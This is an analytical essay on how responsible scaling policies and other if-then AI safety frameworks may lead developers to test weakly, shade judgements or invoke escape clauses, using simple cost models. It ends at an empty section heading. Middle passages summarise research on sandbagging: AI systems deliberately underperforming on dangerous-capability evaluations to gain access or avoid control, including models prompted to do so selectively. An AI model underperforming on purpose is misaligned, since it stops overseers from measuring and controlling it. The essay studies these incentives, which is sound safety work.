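# Incentive effects of responsible scaling policies: how if-then safety frameworks can distort developers' behaviour

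## How an if-then safety framework works

An if-then safety framework is a published policy in which a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) promises to have certain protections in place if one of its models turns out to have a certain dangerous capability. If the protections aren't ready, the developer holds the model back, or stops building more capable ones, until they are. The best-known example is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. The general form comes from *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a September 2023 proposal by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

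"Scaling" means making models more capable, whether with more computing power or better methods. Developers make conditional promises because they can't fully predict what a larger model will be able to do. In remarks at the UK's AI Safety Summit, Anthropic compared this to a car industry in which each new car model might develop a dangerous power, such as accelerating to supersonic speed. A carmaker in that position would want to check every new model for such powers and decide beforehand what to do if it found one.

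### One threshold, from threat to delay

The standard example of an if-then framework concerns AI help with making a biological weapon. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea, explained the example in detail in a September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Some chemical and biological weapons are fairly cheap to make for a person with the right expertise, but few people have that expertise, and fewer still would want to use it for mass killing. A large language model (the kind of AI behind Claude and ChatGPT) that could stand in for an expert adviser, for instance by diagnosing a failed step from a photograph, would give the same help to any determined person with access.

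The developer then turns this threat into a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous capability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. Karnofsky imagines a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. He puts the threshold where the model gives that person a substantial chance (more than 10%, say) of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Anthropic and OpenAI define the threshold more loosely, without a number for how much help is enough. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. OpenAI's threshold, as reproduced in the December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), is "meaningful"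 assistance to novices in creating known threats, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021.

A developer could in principle set a limit on the risk itself. In US aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, regard such limits as more principled, but they consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. Capability is easier to estimate than risk and a better guide to danger than computing power, and they recommend that companies rely mainly on capability limits for now.

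Ideally, researchers would test whether a model has crossed the threshold by giving novices money, basic equipment and the model, telling them to make and release a weapon, and comparing them with a control group that has no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky describes several substitutes. Volunteers could attempt the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless pathogen. A human expert could stand in for the model over chat, which would show researchers where advice helps most and give them transcripts to turn into automated questions. The cheapest tests, which were also the most common when he wrote, check whether the model can answer questions about biology and chemistry. Test designers deliberately make these easier than the real task, so a poor score is decent evidence that the model is far from the threshold, but a good score is much weaker evidence that the model has crossed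 it.

A low score is evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability only if the testers tried hard to bring out the most the model can do. This effort is called elicitation, and it can involve prompting, tools or further training. A model trained to refuse dangerous questions may score badly because it refuses, even though it may still have the knowledge. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic therefore tests versions without that training, and considers what a realistic attacker could add with expert prompts, extra software or fine-tuning (a short round of further training). The first RSP, from Anthropic (2023), counted a model as past the threshold if extra techniques costing less than 1% as much as its training could take it there.

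Under that first policy, Anthropic would also test every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is roughly the computing power it would have taken to train the same model without improvements in method. It aimed to set the alarm at one sixth of the level that really worried it. A model just below the alarm could then grow fourfold before the next test, to about two thirds of the worrying level, and that test should still catch it in time. This works only if the alarm is where Anthropic thinks it is. By 2025 the three-month interval had become six months.

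After the tests comes the declaration, the developer's formal finding that a model has reached a threshold, or that the developer can no longer show it to be below. The second half of that definition matters a good deal. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic's staff write a report arguing that the threshold is still comfortably far away. They have to show that:

- they have mapped the likely threats;
- the tests give strong evidence that the model lacks the skills;
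- researchers with an attacker's resources could not draw those skills out.

They also forecast what further training and elicitation might add before the next round. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the argument holds. Before going ahead, they share the decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of Anthropic's governing bodies. If the argument fails, the company acts as though the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic foresaw a period, possibly a long one, in which it could not show that a model was close to the threshold but could not rule out the danger either. If it applies the safeguards for that reason, without finding that the model has the capability, it is making a precautionary declaration.

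The declaration triggers the required safeguards, meaning the security and deployment protections that the framework demands once a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic groups them into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it modelled loosely on the US biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Strictly, "ASL-3" names a set of protections, though people also speak of "an ASL-3 model". The novice-weapons threshold calls for ASL-3, which has two parts:

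- **Deployment:** people who keep trying to misuse the model should be highly unlikely to get consistent, seriously useful help. Anthropic's means include refusals, monitoring, trial attacks by experts ("red-teaming") and quick repair of any "jailbreak", a prompt that gets round the refusals.
- **Security:** criminals, terrorists and corporate spies should have great difficulty stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anthropic expected this to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees. State hackers who single out the company are beyond what ASL-3 covers.

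Neither part is much use alone, since anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training and analyse the model if test results called for safeguards that weren't ready. If the tests had been too sensitive, the company would write new ones and resume training. Otherwise it would wait until the safeguards existed. The 2025 version begins with interim measures that must give the same level of assurance as the missing safeguards, such as blocking certain answers or substituting a weaker model in one subject. If those fail, Anthropic withdraws the model from customers or, where security is the problem, deletes the weights. It expected to need such steps rarely.

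### Training, release and internal use

A framework can pause the training of new models, the release of a finished model, or the company's own use of it. People often refer to all three as "the pause", but in practice one can happen without the others.

In its bioweapons example, METR separates the risk of deploying a model from the risk of possessing one. A developer that cannot stop users from getting weapons help should not deploy the model, even to its own staff. A developer that cannot protect the weights should secure them as well as it can, and build no more models with that capability until its security improves. Anthropic's first policy made the same distinction. Its "containment" measures addressed the risk of merely possessing a model, so they covered training and storage, while its "deployment" measures covered use inside and outside the company. At ASL-3, Anthropic would log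 its own staff's use, keep the logs for at least 30 days and monitor them for abnormal activity.

In the text that METR reproduces, OpenAI's requirements depend on severity. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release and security controls during development. A model at the "Critical" level needs safeguards during development whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Google DeepMind requires the same approval for a large-scale internal rollout as for an external release, but only for models that can speed up AI research. This fits the threat, since such a model could do much of its work without being released.

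### How the frameworks spread

Anthropic's first RSP took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published its general proposal. The two were connected. Anthropic credited the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals (METR's name at the time), and METR credited Christiano with much of the intellectual content. METR's proposal named five components of a good policy: limits on capability, protections, evaluation procedures, a response that includes readiness to pause, and accountability to people who can check whether the developer keeps its commitments.

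Anthropic (2026) recounts that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper reprints the key passages, which commit each company to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable and to explain how it will stay within them. In the extreme, a company commits not to develop or deploy a model at all. The companies set the thresholds themselves, with input from "trusted actors" such as their home governments. Companies had been using different names for these policies, and Karnofsky called them "if-then commitments", a term he credited to an earlier paper. He later led the February 2026 revision of Anthropic's policy.

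By December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with published policies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Williams and Freund give the same total in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* in March 2026. The "if-then" label fits some of these policies better than others. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Six other signatories of the Seoul commitments, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published no framework when METR compiled its index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

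### What the design was meant to achieve

Looking back, Anthropic describes the first aim as an internal forcing function, a commitment that makes an organisation finish work by a certain point because missing it would harm or embarrass the organisation. If a model cannot launch without strong security, the people who want to launch it have a reason to care about security. In the Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky cites an early sign of this. Anthropic had reported that its security, red-teaming and other groups had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of meeting ASL-3 in time. Anthropic also hoped that rivals would copy the policy and compete on safeguards.

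A second aim was to prepare for regulation. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not offer them as a substitute for law. But nobody yet knew which tests to run, how often to run them, or what protections each result should require, and companies could experiment faster than legislatures. Regulators could later build on working practices and hire people with experience.

The third aim was shared knowledge of risk. Anthropic hoped that people outside the company would take notice when a model reached a threshold. The company would install its own safeguards, then take the evidence to governments and other developers so that they would act too. This mattered most for the later thresholds, where Anthropic doubted that one company could provide enough protection alone.

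Some people concerned about AI were already demanding an immediate pause rather than a conditional one, and Karnofsky had sympathy for that demand. A comment addressed to him by the critic simeon c quotes him as saying that the world would pause now if it were up to him, but that he was less sure about a partial pause. The conditional version was attractive largely because people who disagreed about the danger could all accept it. Someone who expects dangerous capabilities soon should expect the safeguards to apply soon, while someone who thinks the worry overblown should expect the framework to require little more than some testing. Dangerous capabilities also seemed likely to arrive together with very useful ones, in medical research for example, and a developer with good enough protections could keep offering the useful ones.

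simeon c's objection was that this makes RSPs a good compromise with people more optimistic than Karnofsky, which is a narrower claim than that they are good policy. METR gave some ground in October 2023. After feedback from readers, it revised its page out of concern that they would take it to be offering conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate one, if the world could achieve that globally and reliably. It had also suggested an escape clause for developers whose less careful rivals press ahead.

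METR made its main argument conditional on the evaluations being accurate enough. Their accuracy depends partly on the science of measuring what models can do and partly on who does the measuring. Under these frameworks the developer sets the threshold, runs or commissions the tests, and judges the result. A positive finding can mean expensive safeguards and perhaps a late launch for the developer, while a negative one lets its work continue. The designers recognised this problem. METR made accountability one of its five components, and Karnofsky wrote that long-run success would probably depend on qualified outside auditors and on regulation. It is still unclear how much the consequences of a positive finding affect how hard developers look for the capability, when they declare it and where they set the threshold.

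## In theory: what a costly threshold rewards

When a developer declares that its model has reached a capability threshold, the developer pays for much of what follows. A short example with invented figures shows how this cost could change the developer's behaviour.

Suppose a developer has a finished AI model and thinks there is a probability p that it is over the threshold. If the developer declares that the model is over, it loses an amount D, mostly through delay, because the launch has to wait for safeguards and some customers go elsewhere. If it stays silent, it loses nothing when the model is below the threshold and L when the model is over. L combines the exposure when outsiders find out with the share of the harm the developer has to bear. The average loss from staying silent is p × L, so a developer that looks only at its private interest should declare if p × L is more than D,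 which means if p is more than D/L.

With L set at 500, the private trigger depends on the cost of declaring:

| Cost of declaring (D) | Private trigger (D/L) | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.10 | Declares on a modest suspicion |
| 400 | 0.80 | Declares only when it is fairly sure |
| 600 | 1.20 | Never declares, since no probability is above 1 |

Every row describes the same developer, with the same staff and attitude to risk. Someone who had watched it only at cheap thresholds would call it cautious, and would probably mispredict its behaviour at an expensive one.

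In practice, L is likely to be well below the total harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a market failure in which many of the harms from AI fall on third parties, and companies have less reason to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. D can be large partly because of rivals. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the advantage of moving first can lead companies to deploy prematurely.

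A developer can make up for the difference by publishing a policy with a lower trigger than its private one. Suppose that an undeclared dangerous model would cause a total loss of about 1,330, of which the developer bears 500, and that the loss from delay is 400 for both society and the developer. The rule that gave 0.80 for the developer alone gives 400/1,330, or 0.30, for society. A developer that wanted to take other people's losses into account could promise, before it had any dangerous model, to declare at 0.30. It would then have to declare against its private interest whenever its belief fell between 0.30 and 0.80.

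### How a test becomes unwelcome

Take the case where D is 400, and suppose the developer has promised to declare at 0.3 and means to keep the promise. It currently puts the probability that its model is over the threshold at 0.2, so it doesn't have to declare yet. Suppose also that a new test becomes available and costs nothing to run. With probability 0.3 the result is worrying and the developer's belief rises to 0.5. Otherwise its belief falls to about 0.07, because the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, have to average out to the starting belief of 0.2.

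- Without the test, the developer stays silent, at an expected cost of 0.2 × 500 = 100.
- With the test, it has a 0.3 chance of having to declare, which costs 0.3 × 400 = 120 on average. If the result is reassuring, the small remaining risk adds 0.7 × 0.07 × 500, or about 25. The total is 145.

Running the test therefore leaves the developer 45 worse off, even though the test is free and informative. The expected cost to society as a whole falls by about 80, from 267 to 187.

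The developer's loss comes entirely from the gap between the promised trigger and its private one. Without the promise, it would stay silent even after the worrying result, since silence at a belief of 0.5 costs 250 and declaring costs 400. Its expected cost would be 100 with or without the test, so it would have no reason to run the test or avoid it. The promise raises the cost after a worrying result from 250 to 400, and because that result occurs three times in ten, the expected cost rises by 0.3 × 150 = 45. Only a developer that intends to keep its promise therefore has a reason to avoid the test, since one prepared to ignore its own policy could see the result and carry on.

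Developers would still welcome some tests. If declaring costs only 50, a developer at 0.2 would declare straight away, and the test would cut its expected cost from 50 to 40, because a reassuring result would spare it the declaration. Even when D is 400, the developer would welcome a conclusive test. Such a test would reveal a dangerous model with probability 0.2, at an average cost of 80, and would otherwise remove the worry completely. The developer has reason to avoid a test that may well leave it between the two triggers. Unfortunately, many of the cheap biology tests are like this, since a high score raises suspicion without settling whether the model is dangerous.

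The developer's incentives also depend on how the rule treats a model that hasn't been tested. A rule like Anthropic's counts a model as over the threshold unless staff can argue convincingly that it isn't. A developer that skipped the test would therefore have to declare, at a cost of 400, which is much worse than the 145 for an honest test. But if reviewers accept an argument based on a test too weak to find anything, the developer's expected cost stays at 100. Putting the burden of proof on the developer thus discourages skipping the test but leaves an incentive to run a weak one.

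### The closest published models

Economists had a version of this result well before AI developers wrote safety frameworks. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2012) use a model to compare requiring firms to disclose what they learn about their products' risks with letting them choose whether to disclose it. For any given amount of information, mandatory disclosure is better because consumers can use the information. But firms acquire more information when disclosure is voluntary, since they can keep quiet about bad news, and this effect can be large enough to make voluntary disclosure better overall.

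A promise to declare resembles the compulsory rule, and a developer's reluctance to run an unwelcome test is a small-scale example of the same effect. The comparison is inexact, though. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, information is valuable because buyers can act on it, whereas most victims of an AI-assisted weapon would not be the developer's customers. Developers also usually promise to test as well as to declare, so they can choose to know less but not to know nothing.

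Much of the formal work on strategic behaviour in AI evaluations treats the AI system, not its developer, as the party with something to gain. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) quotes the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and points out that if a lower score leads to more access, a more capable system has an incentive to underperform. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) models an AI agent that alone knows its capability and chooses how well to perform on an evaluation, up to that limit. With some probability, the evaluator's raw score becomes public and affects how much control the agent faces later. If that probability is zero, the agent performs as well as it can. As the probability rises, the incentive to hold back grows, even though the test is the same.

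A developer that controls elicitation is in a similar position to the agent. It can make a model look weaker than it is but not stronger, and it faces consequences that depend on the score. The main difference is that the agent knows its capability and hides it, while a developer often doesn't know how capable its model is until it has done the elicitation. The developer's easiest course is to avoid finding out, which requires less dishonesty than hiding a known capability and leaves less evidence.

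This analysis shows the direction of the incentive effects but not their size. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025), which also uses simple game theory on AI testing, warns against putting too much weight on results that hold in the model but not in reality. The same warning applies to the sketch, which treats a company as one person with one belief and leaves out everything that doesn't fit into D or L.

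### Where the pressure can go

A developer that has promised to declare at 0.3 can lower its expected cost in several ways. The designers of if-then frameworks wanted it to finish the safeguards early, so that D, the cost of declaring, is small when it has to declare. Suppose the developer expects to have to declare next year with probability 0.5. Work that cuts D from 400 to 50 is then worth 175 to it. This incentive is the forcing function, and it gets stronger as the threshold gets more expensive. But it depends on having time left to do the work. If the model is finished before the safeguards are, the developer can save money only in worse ways.

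Weak elicitation is probably the easiest of these, because nobody has to lie. A team can stop after two weeks when six would have found more, or leave out a round of fine-tuning that a determined attacker would try. It can then report accurately that it did not find the capability. Developers could also conceal capabilities deliberately. *AI Sandbagging*, a conference paper on strategic underperformance in evaluations, notes that developers as well as AI systems may have an incentive to understate what a system can do. The researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while maintaining their performance on harmless ones. The experiment shows that selective underperformance is technically feasible, but not that any developer has done it.

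A developer can also test late or seldom. At a belief of 0.2, it does not have to declare anything until something raises that belief. The delay may be unintentional, because people with deadlines put other work first. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models how well testing tracks rising danger and describes two possible failures, a growing bias in estimates of the danger and a growing lag before testers notice that a model has crossed a threshold. The paper treats competition as a barrier to good testing, since it draws resources into deploying capabilities and leaves less time to build tests. The bias can also change much faster at higher levels of capability, so neglecting testing may do a lot of harm near the thresholds that matter, even if it did little with weaker models.

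A developer can avoid crossing a threshold by adding conditions to its wording before any test takes place. Suppose the developer believes with probability 0.5 that its model can give a novice serious help with a weapon. If the policy also requires that the help work without correction from an expert, and the developer thinks this would hold in half of those cases, the probability of being over the threshold falls to 0.25. That is below the promised trigger, although the model is exactly as dangerous as before. An extra condition may have a good purpose, such as excluding harmless models, but an outsider reading the policy would find it hard to tell whether it did.

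Koessler and colleagues argue that companies have strong incentives to decide in hindsight that a risk was acceptable, and that setting a limit on risk in advance makes this harder. But they also argue that such a limit increases the incentive to produce a low risk estimate. Estimating risk involves so much uncertainty and judgement that a company can arrive at the answer it wants and still look plausible. Capability is easier to estimate, so a capability threshold should leave less room for skewed estimates. It still leaves some, especially in the grey zone, where a developer can no longer show that risk is low but cannot convince others that it is high.

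In the sketch, a developer can gain by reading an ambiguous result in its own favour. If the evidence supports a belief of 0.5 and the developer talks itself down to just under 0.3, it avoids a declaration costing 400 and takes on an expected cost of 250, a private gain of 150. At the cheap threshold, where declaring costs 50, the same self-deception would lose it 200. One would therefore expect disputes over how to read evidence to lean in the developer's favour mainly where declaring is expensive.

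The pressure continues after a declaration, because the delay lasts until somebody decides that the safeguards are good enough. Suppose the cost of 400 comes from eight months of delay at 50 a month. A developer that accepts its safeguards after two months loses only 100, and its private trigger drops from 0.80 to 0.20. It will then declare readily, even earlier than its policy demands. An observer may take this as a sign that the framework is working, but a prompt declaration is reassuring only if the safeguards are sound.

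The people who test those safeguards may also benefit from a short delay. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which illustrates how a developer might argue that its protections are adequate, considers a red team whose members hold shares in the developer. They would have a reason to do the job badly, since a failed attack makes the model more likely to ship.

Finally, a developer can do only the minimum that a requirement demands. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) analyses two firms, one that makes a general-purpose model and one that adapts it for a particular field, each of which decides how much to invest in safety. If a regulator sets a minimum just below the level of safety the firms would have reached anyway, the first firm can be better off when both do exactly the minimum, and the final product is then less safe than it would have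 been with no rule. This can happen only if the firms comply minimally and the minimum is below the unregulated level. The analysis concerns regulation of two firms that share the work, so it applies only loosely to a company's own policy, but it shows that a requirement can displace safety work that firms would have done anyway.

A company that reports on itself repeatedly can combine several of these choices. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) simulates companies under continuous audit that have discretion over the timing of their reports, the definitions they use and the populations they cover. It is a synthetic stress test and is not meant to describe how real companies behave. Still, it suggests that restricting one kind of discretion leaves the others available, so a developer under strict rules about test dates can still choose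 generous definitions.

### The argument in 2023

Critics made many of these points in 2023, when the policies were new, partly in response to *RSPs are pauses done right*, a post which defended the policies as "evaluation-gated scaling". The post argued that calls for a pause were vague, and that good RSPs were a concrete policy and a necessary first step.

One critic replied that in practice the rule would be to keep scaling unless the company's own evaluation team managed to bring out a dangerous capability. The team would have a conflict of interest, because a finding could lead to delay, public criticism and lost revenue. Outside evaluators would not fully solve the problem, since the company could hire a lenient or inexperienced firm. The critic also expected safeguards just strong enough to satisfy the policy, which might fail in real use. The post's author answered that the post did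 not advocate this kind of policy, and that RSPs alone were not enough. This is a fair answer to a charge of complacency, but it doesn't explain why an evaluation team would look as hard as it could for a capability its employer didn't want it to find.

A commenter challenged METR's proposal on similar grounds, wanting a clear threshold that would almost completely stop development and that nobody could game, and not seeing how the policies supplied one. A defender was optimistic about finding thresholds below the dangerous level that people could not game "too much". Others pointed to safety buffers, such as the early alarm in Anthropic's first policy.

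Buffers are a good answer to honest error, but they don't help with incentives. In the sketch, a buffer amounts to a lower promised trigger. If the developer had promised to declare at 0.6, it would lose nothing extra by running the test that might raise its belief to 0.5. With the promise at 0.3, it loses 45 by running the same test. With a trigger of 0.6, though, the worrying result would also change nothing, so this is not a reason to drop buffers. But the more cautious a policy is on paper, the more its developer may lose by testing well.

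Another participant in the METR discussion thought that testers could miss fewer dangers by accepting more false alarms, but expected correctly calibrated standards to look overly conservative to most people, which would make it hard to persuade companies to adopt standards that worked. A separate objection was that METR described the commitments as conditional on risks, when they are really conditional on the risks that the developer notices. This matters because the developer can influence how many risks it notices.

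simeon c, the critic who had objected to the policies as a compromise, also compared them with standard risk management and found them too vague to hold anyone to. A policy might call some outcome "unlikely" without saying whether that meant one in ten or one in a thousand. If the outcome then happened, nobody could tell whether the company had managed the risk badly or had been unlucky. To the reply that these were first versions and would get stricter, he answered that he would like to see evidence of that happening within five years in any industry. He expected companies to implement weak policies unless governments intervened.

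A defender of the policies found this frustrating, writing that everyone agreed the existing ones were insufficient and that the real disagreement was political, over whether adopting an imperfect policy now makes better regulation easier or harder to get later. The defender thought it makes it easier, because AI's growing economic importance will keep producing new opportunities to legislate. In saying so, the defender concedes quite a lot, because if the policies are valuable mainly as a step towards law, their value depends on how soon the law arrives and how much the distortions matter in the meantime.

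Participants also disagreed about how much a company's motives matter. Some thought that people who trusted Anthropic would expect its policy to improve, while more cynical people would expect "safety-washing", the appearance of caution without the substance. Others replied that motives mattered little, since outsiders could read a policy, say where it fell short and press for something better. The sketch partly supports them, because a well-meaning company faces the same D as a cynical one. But outsiders can press only on what they can see, and although the wording of a threshold is public, the number of weeks a team spent on elicitation may not be.

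### What pushes the other way

The assumption so far that the developer cares only about its own costs is too pessimistic in at least one respect, because some of the people who decide may care about the harm to others for its own sake. If they gave that harm full weight, they would put L at 1,330, their trigger would be 0.30, and keeping the promise would require only what they already wanted to do. Staff who care about the harm matter even if the executives don't share their concern, since a company that overrules its safety team may lose people it needs or have its decisions reported in the press. How much this matters depends on whether employees can speak out. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) listed the lack of whistleblower protections and the non-disclosure agreements that many employees and contracted evaluators had signed among the barriers to reporting results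 to the US government.

Reputation can affect both L and D. Being exposed for hiding a dangerous capability would be expensive for a company, which raises L. A declaration can also have commercial value, because it shows large customers that the supplier is careful and advertises a powerful model, so D may be smaller than the cost of the delay alone.

Such forces can remove the problem if they are strong enough. Suppose that appearing careful is worth 150 to the developer, which lowers D from 400 to 250, and that fear of exposure doubles L to 1,000. The private trigger falls to 0.25, below the promised 0.3. The test that used to raise the developer's expected cost from 100 to 145 now lowers it from 200 to 125, so the developer wants to run it. Whether a costly threshold distorts behaviour therefore depends on the size of D and L in real companies, which can't be worked out from theory alone.

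Legal liability could encourage or discourage safer behaviour. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that the prospect of adverse judgments or costly settlements can push companies to adopt safer practices. Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that the same prospect can discourage frontier developers from investigating and disclosing novel risks. He finds this especially disturbing because society relies so heavily on those developers to discover the risks.

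Both can be right, since liability raises the cost of having a dangerous model and may also raise the cost of having known about it. Suppose the developer in the sketch has made no promise to declare, but silence after a worrying test costs 700 instead of 500 because a court would treat its knowledge as an aggravating factor. At a belief of 0.5, the developer would still stay silent, at an expected cost of 350. The test would raise its total expected cost from 100 to 130, so it would have a reason not to run the test even without a safety framework.

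The type of liability matters here. Under a negligence rule, a company pays if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. In Polinsky and Shavell (2006), the working-paper version of *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, firms still gather more information under voluntary disclosure if the rule is negligence. Under strict liability, they are indifferent about revealing what they know, and mandatory and voluntary disclosure become equivalent. In the sketch, full strict liability would make L equal to the total harm and close the gap between the triggers. But the harm from the catastrophes that these frameworks address could exceed everything the company owns, so the company could not be made to pay for all of it.

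Reputational damage and liability also depend on someone finding out. A capability that customers encounter every day will become public whatever the developer says, but one that helps with a biological weapon may stay hidden for a long time, because few outsiders can test for it safely and the people who would misuse it have no reason to report it. If the chance of exposure were low enough to bring L back down from 1,000 to 500, a developer with D at 250 would have a private trigger of 0.5, and acting at the promised trigger of 0.3 would again be against its interest.

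## Competition, escape clauses and marginal risk

Rivals make a delay expensive for the developer and reduce the good it does. If another company already sells a model with the same dangerous capability and weaker protections, an attacker can use that one, so holding back a second model prevents less harm.

In the earlier example, an undeclared dangerous model caused a total loss of 1,330 and a delay caused a loss of 400, so a developer acting for everyone's good would declare once the probability of danger reached 0.30. Suppose a careless rival's model is now available, and the developer's restraint would avert only a quarter of the loss, or about 333. That is less than the 400 lost through delay, so the same developer would not accept the delay even if it were certain that its model was dangerous.

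But that calculation doesn't account for the part of the 400 that is business moving to a rival. The developer loses this business, but the customers still get a model. If it makes up half of the cost, the delay costs society only 200, and the public-spirited trigger is 200/333, or 0.60. On these figures, a careless rival weakens the case for a lone delay but doesn't eliminate it. The result depends heavily on how much of the company's loss is also a loss to society.

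In the February 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research, leaving the world worse off. It added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. The argument is coherent, but any company would find it easy to believe about itself. A developer convinced that it is careful will count each lost customer as a loss for safety, which brings the social cost of delay back up to 400 or more.

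### What the clauses allow

The designers of if-then frameworks expected this problem and wrote escape clauses that let a developer relax its commitments if competitors do not keep similar ones. In its 2023 proposal, METR suggested that a developer might continue scaling if it believed that other companies' scaling posed unacceptably high risks and had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to keep working with governments on immediate limits for everyone, including itself, and tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its scaling "is no longer safe".

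Anthropic's 2023 clause had a much narrower trigger. Williams and Freund recount that the company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a "clearly bad actor" was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless it was stopped, and AI would help with the defence.

The second version, in October 2024, broadened this clause considerably. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another actor "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of its thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case it would invest significantly in making a case to the US government for regulation. An ordinary competitor could therefore trigger the clause, which in 2023 had been written for a bad actor. Anthropic put this provision in a footnote. In the summary at the front, it called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically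 dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and many readers took the commitment to be unconditional.

Karnofsky's 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment offered a shorter sample clause, under which a developer might stop keeping its commitments if an actor not bound by them came close to building more capable models. The clause does not require anyone to show that the rival's model is dangerous.

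OpenAI added its provision in April 2025. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. OpenAI first has to "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must then:

- judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
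- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to back this up.

OpenAI's public summary, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, mentioned only the release of a high-risk system, which is easier for outsiders to check than its development. Fortune (2025) reported that the provision still drew criticism.

Under METR's wording of the escape clause, a developer that uses it admits that its own work has become dangerous, though it need not tell the general public. Under OpenAI's, the developer publicly announces a change of safeguards that it considers harmless overall. Admitting danger would be much more painful for the developer, and it would also give governments much more reason to act.

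OpenAI also takes account of rivals in its ordinary decisions, without using this provision. Because its High biological threshold has a fixed 2021 baseline, later models from competitors don't make that threshold harder to reach. But when OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", among other things. The framework requires OpenAI to announce adjustments made under the formal provision but not these routine judgements, although OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major deployments. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, but it was still applying it in September, when it declared a model Critical in *Path to Astra*.

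### A second judgement to shade

To use an escape clause, a developer has to judge its rivals as well as its own model. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that its model is dangerous, and delay would mean the full loss of 400 to society. The expected loss from going ahead is half of 1,330, or 665, so waiting is worthwhile if it would avert more than about 60% of that loss. The developer should therefore wait if it estimates this share at 65%, but may go ahead if it estimates 55%. Nobody can estimate the share to within ten points, and the lower estimate lets the developer avoid a delay that would be harmful to it.

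The estimate gets lower if the developer thinks its rivals are careless, close behind, or both, but it often won't know whether they are. In 2026 Anthropic conceded that it would often lack the information to tell whether its provisions about competitors applied, and would have to use its best judgement. Karnofsky makes the same point about rivals' protections and even their capabilities, especially for models still in training or used only inside a company. A developer can confirm that a competitor has released a model, but it can only forecast whether one is "on track to imminently pass" a threshold, and it has an interest in the answer. OpenAI's demand for rigorous confirmation is therefore harder to abuse than Anthropic's 2024 wording.

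An escape clause may, however, reduce the incentive to run weak tests, because a developer can declare its model dangerous and continue under the clause instead of pausing. METR's wording partly reverses this by making the clause unpleasant to use. A developer that dreads telling its government that its work is unsafe will hesitate to invoke the clause, but it also has more reason to avoid finding the capability. A clause that is easier to use makes it easier for a developer to be honest about its own model, but more tempting to judge other developers' models unfairly.

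One company's use of an escape clause can also trigger another's. Suppose a small, careless company crosses a threshold, and a large developer responds by lowering its own safeguards. The large developer is now past the threshold without the protections its policy had required, which may satisfy the conditions of a third company's clause. The third company could be right about the facts and still be reacting mainly to the large developer's response to the small one.

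OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits this only somewhat. If a developer's safeguards stop 95 attacks in 100 and a careless rival's stop 50, the developer could weaken its own until they stop only 60 and still be more protective. The only other limit is that the developer must itself judge that the change does not meaningfully raise overall risk.

### How small additions become a large risk

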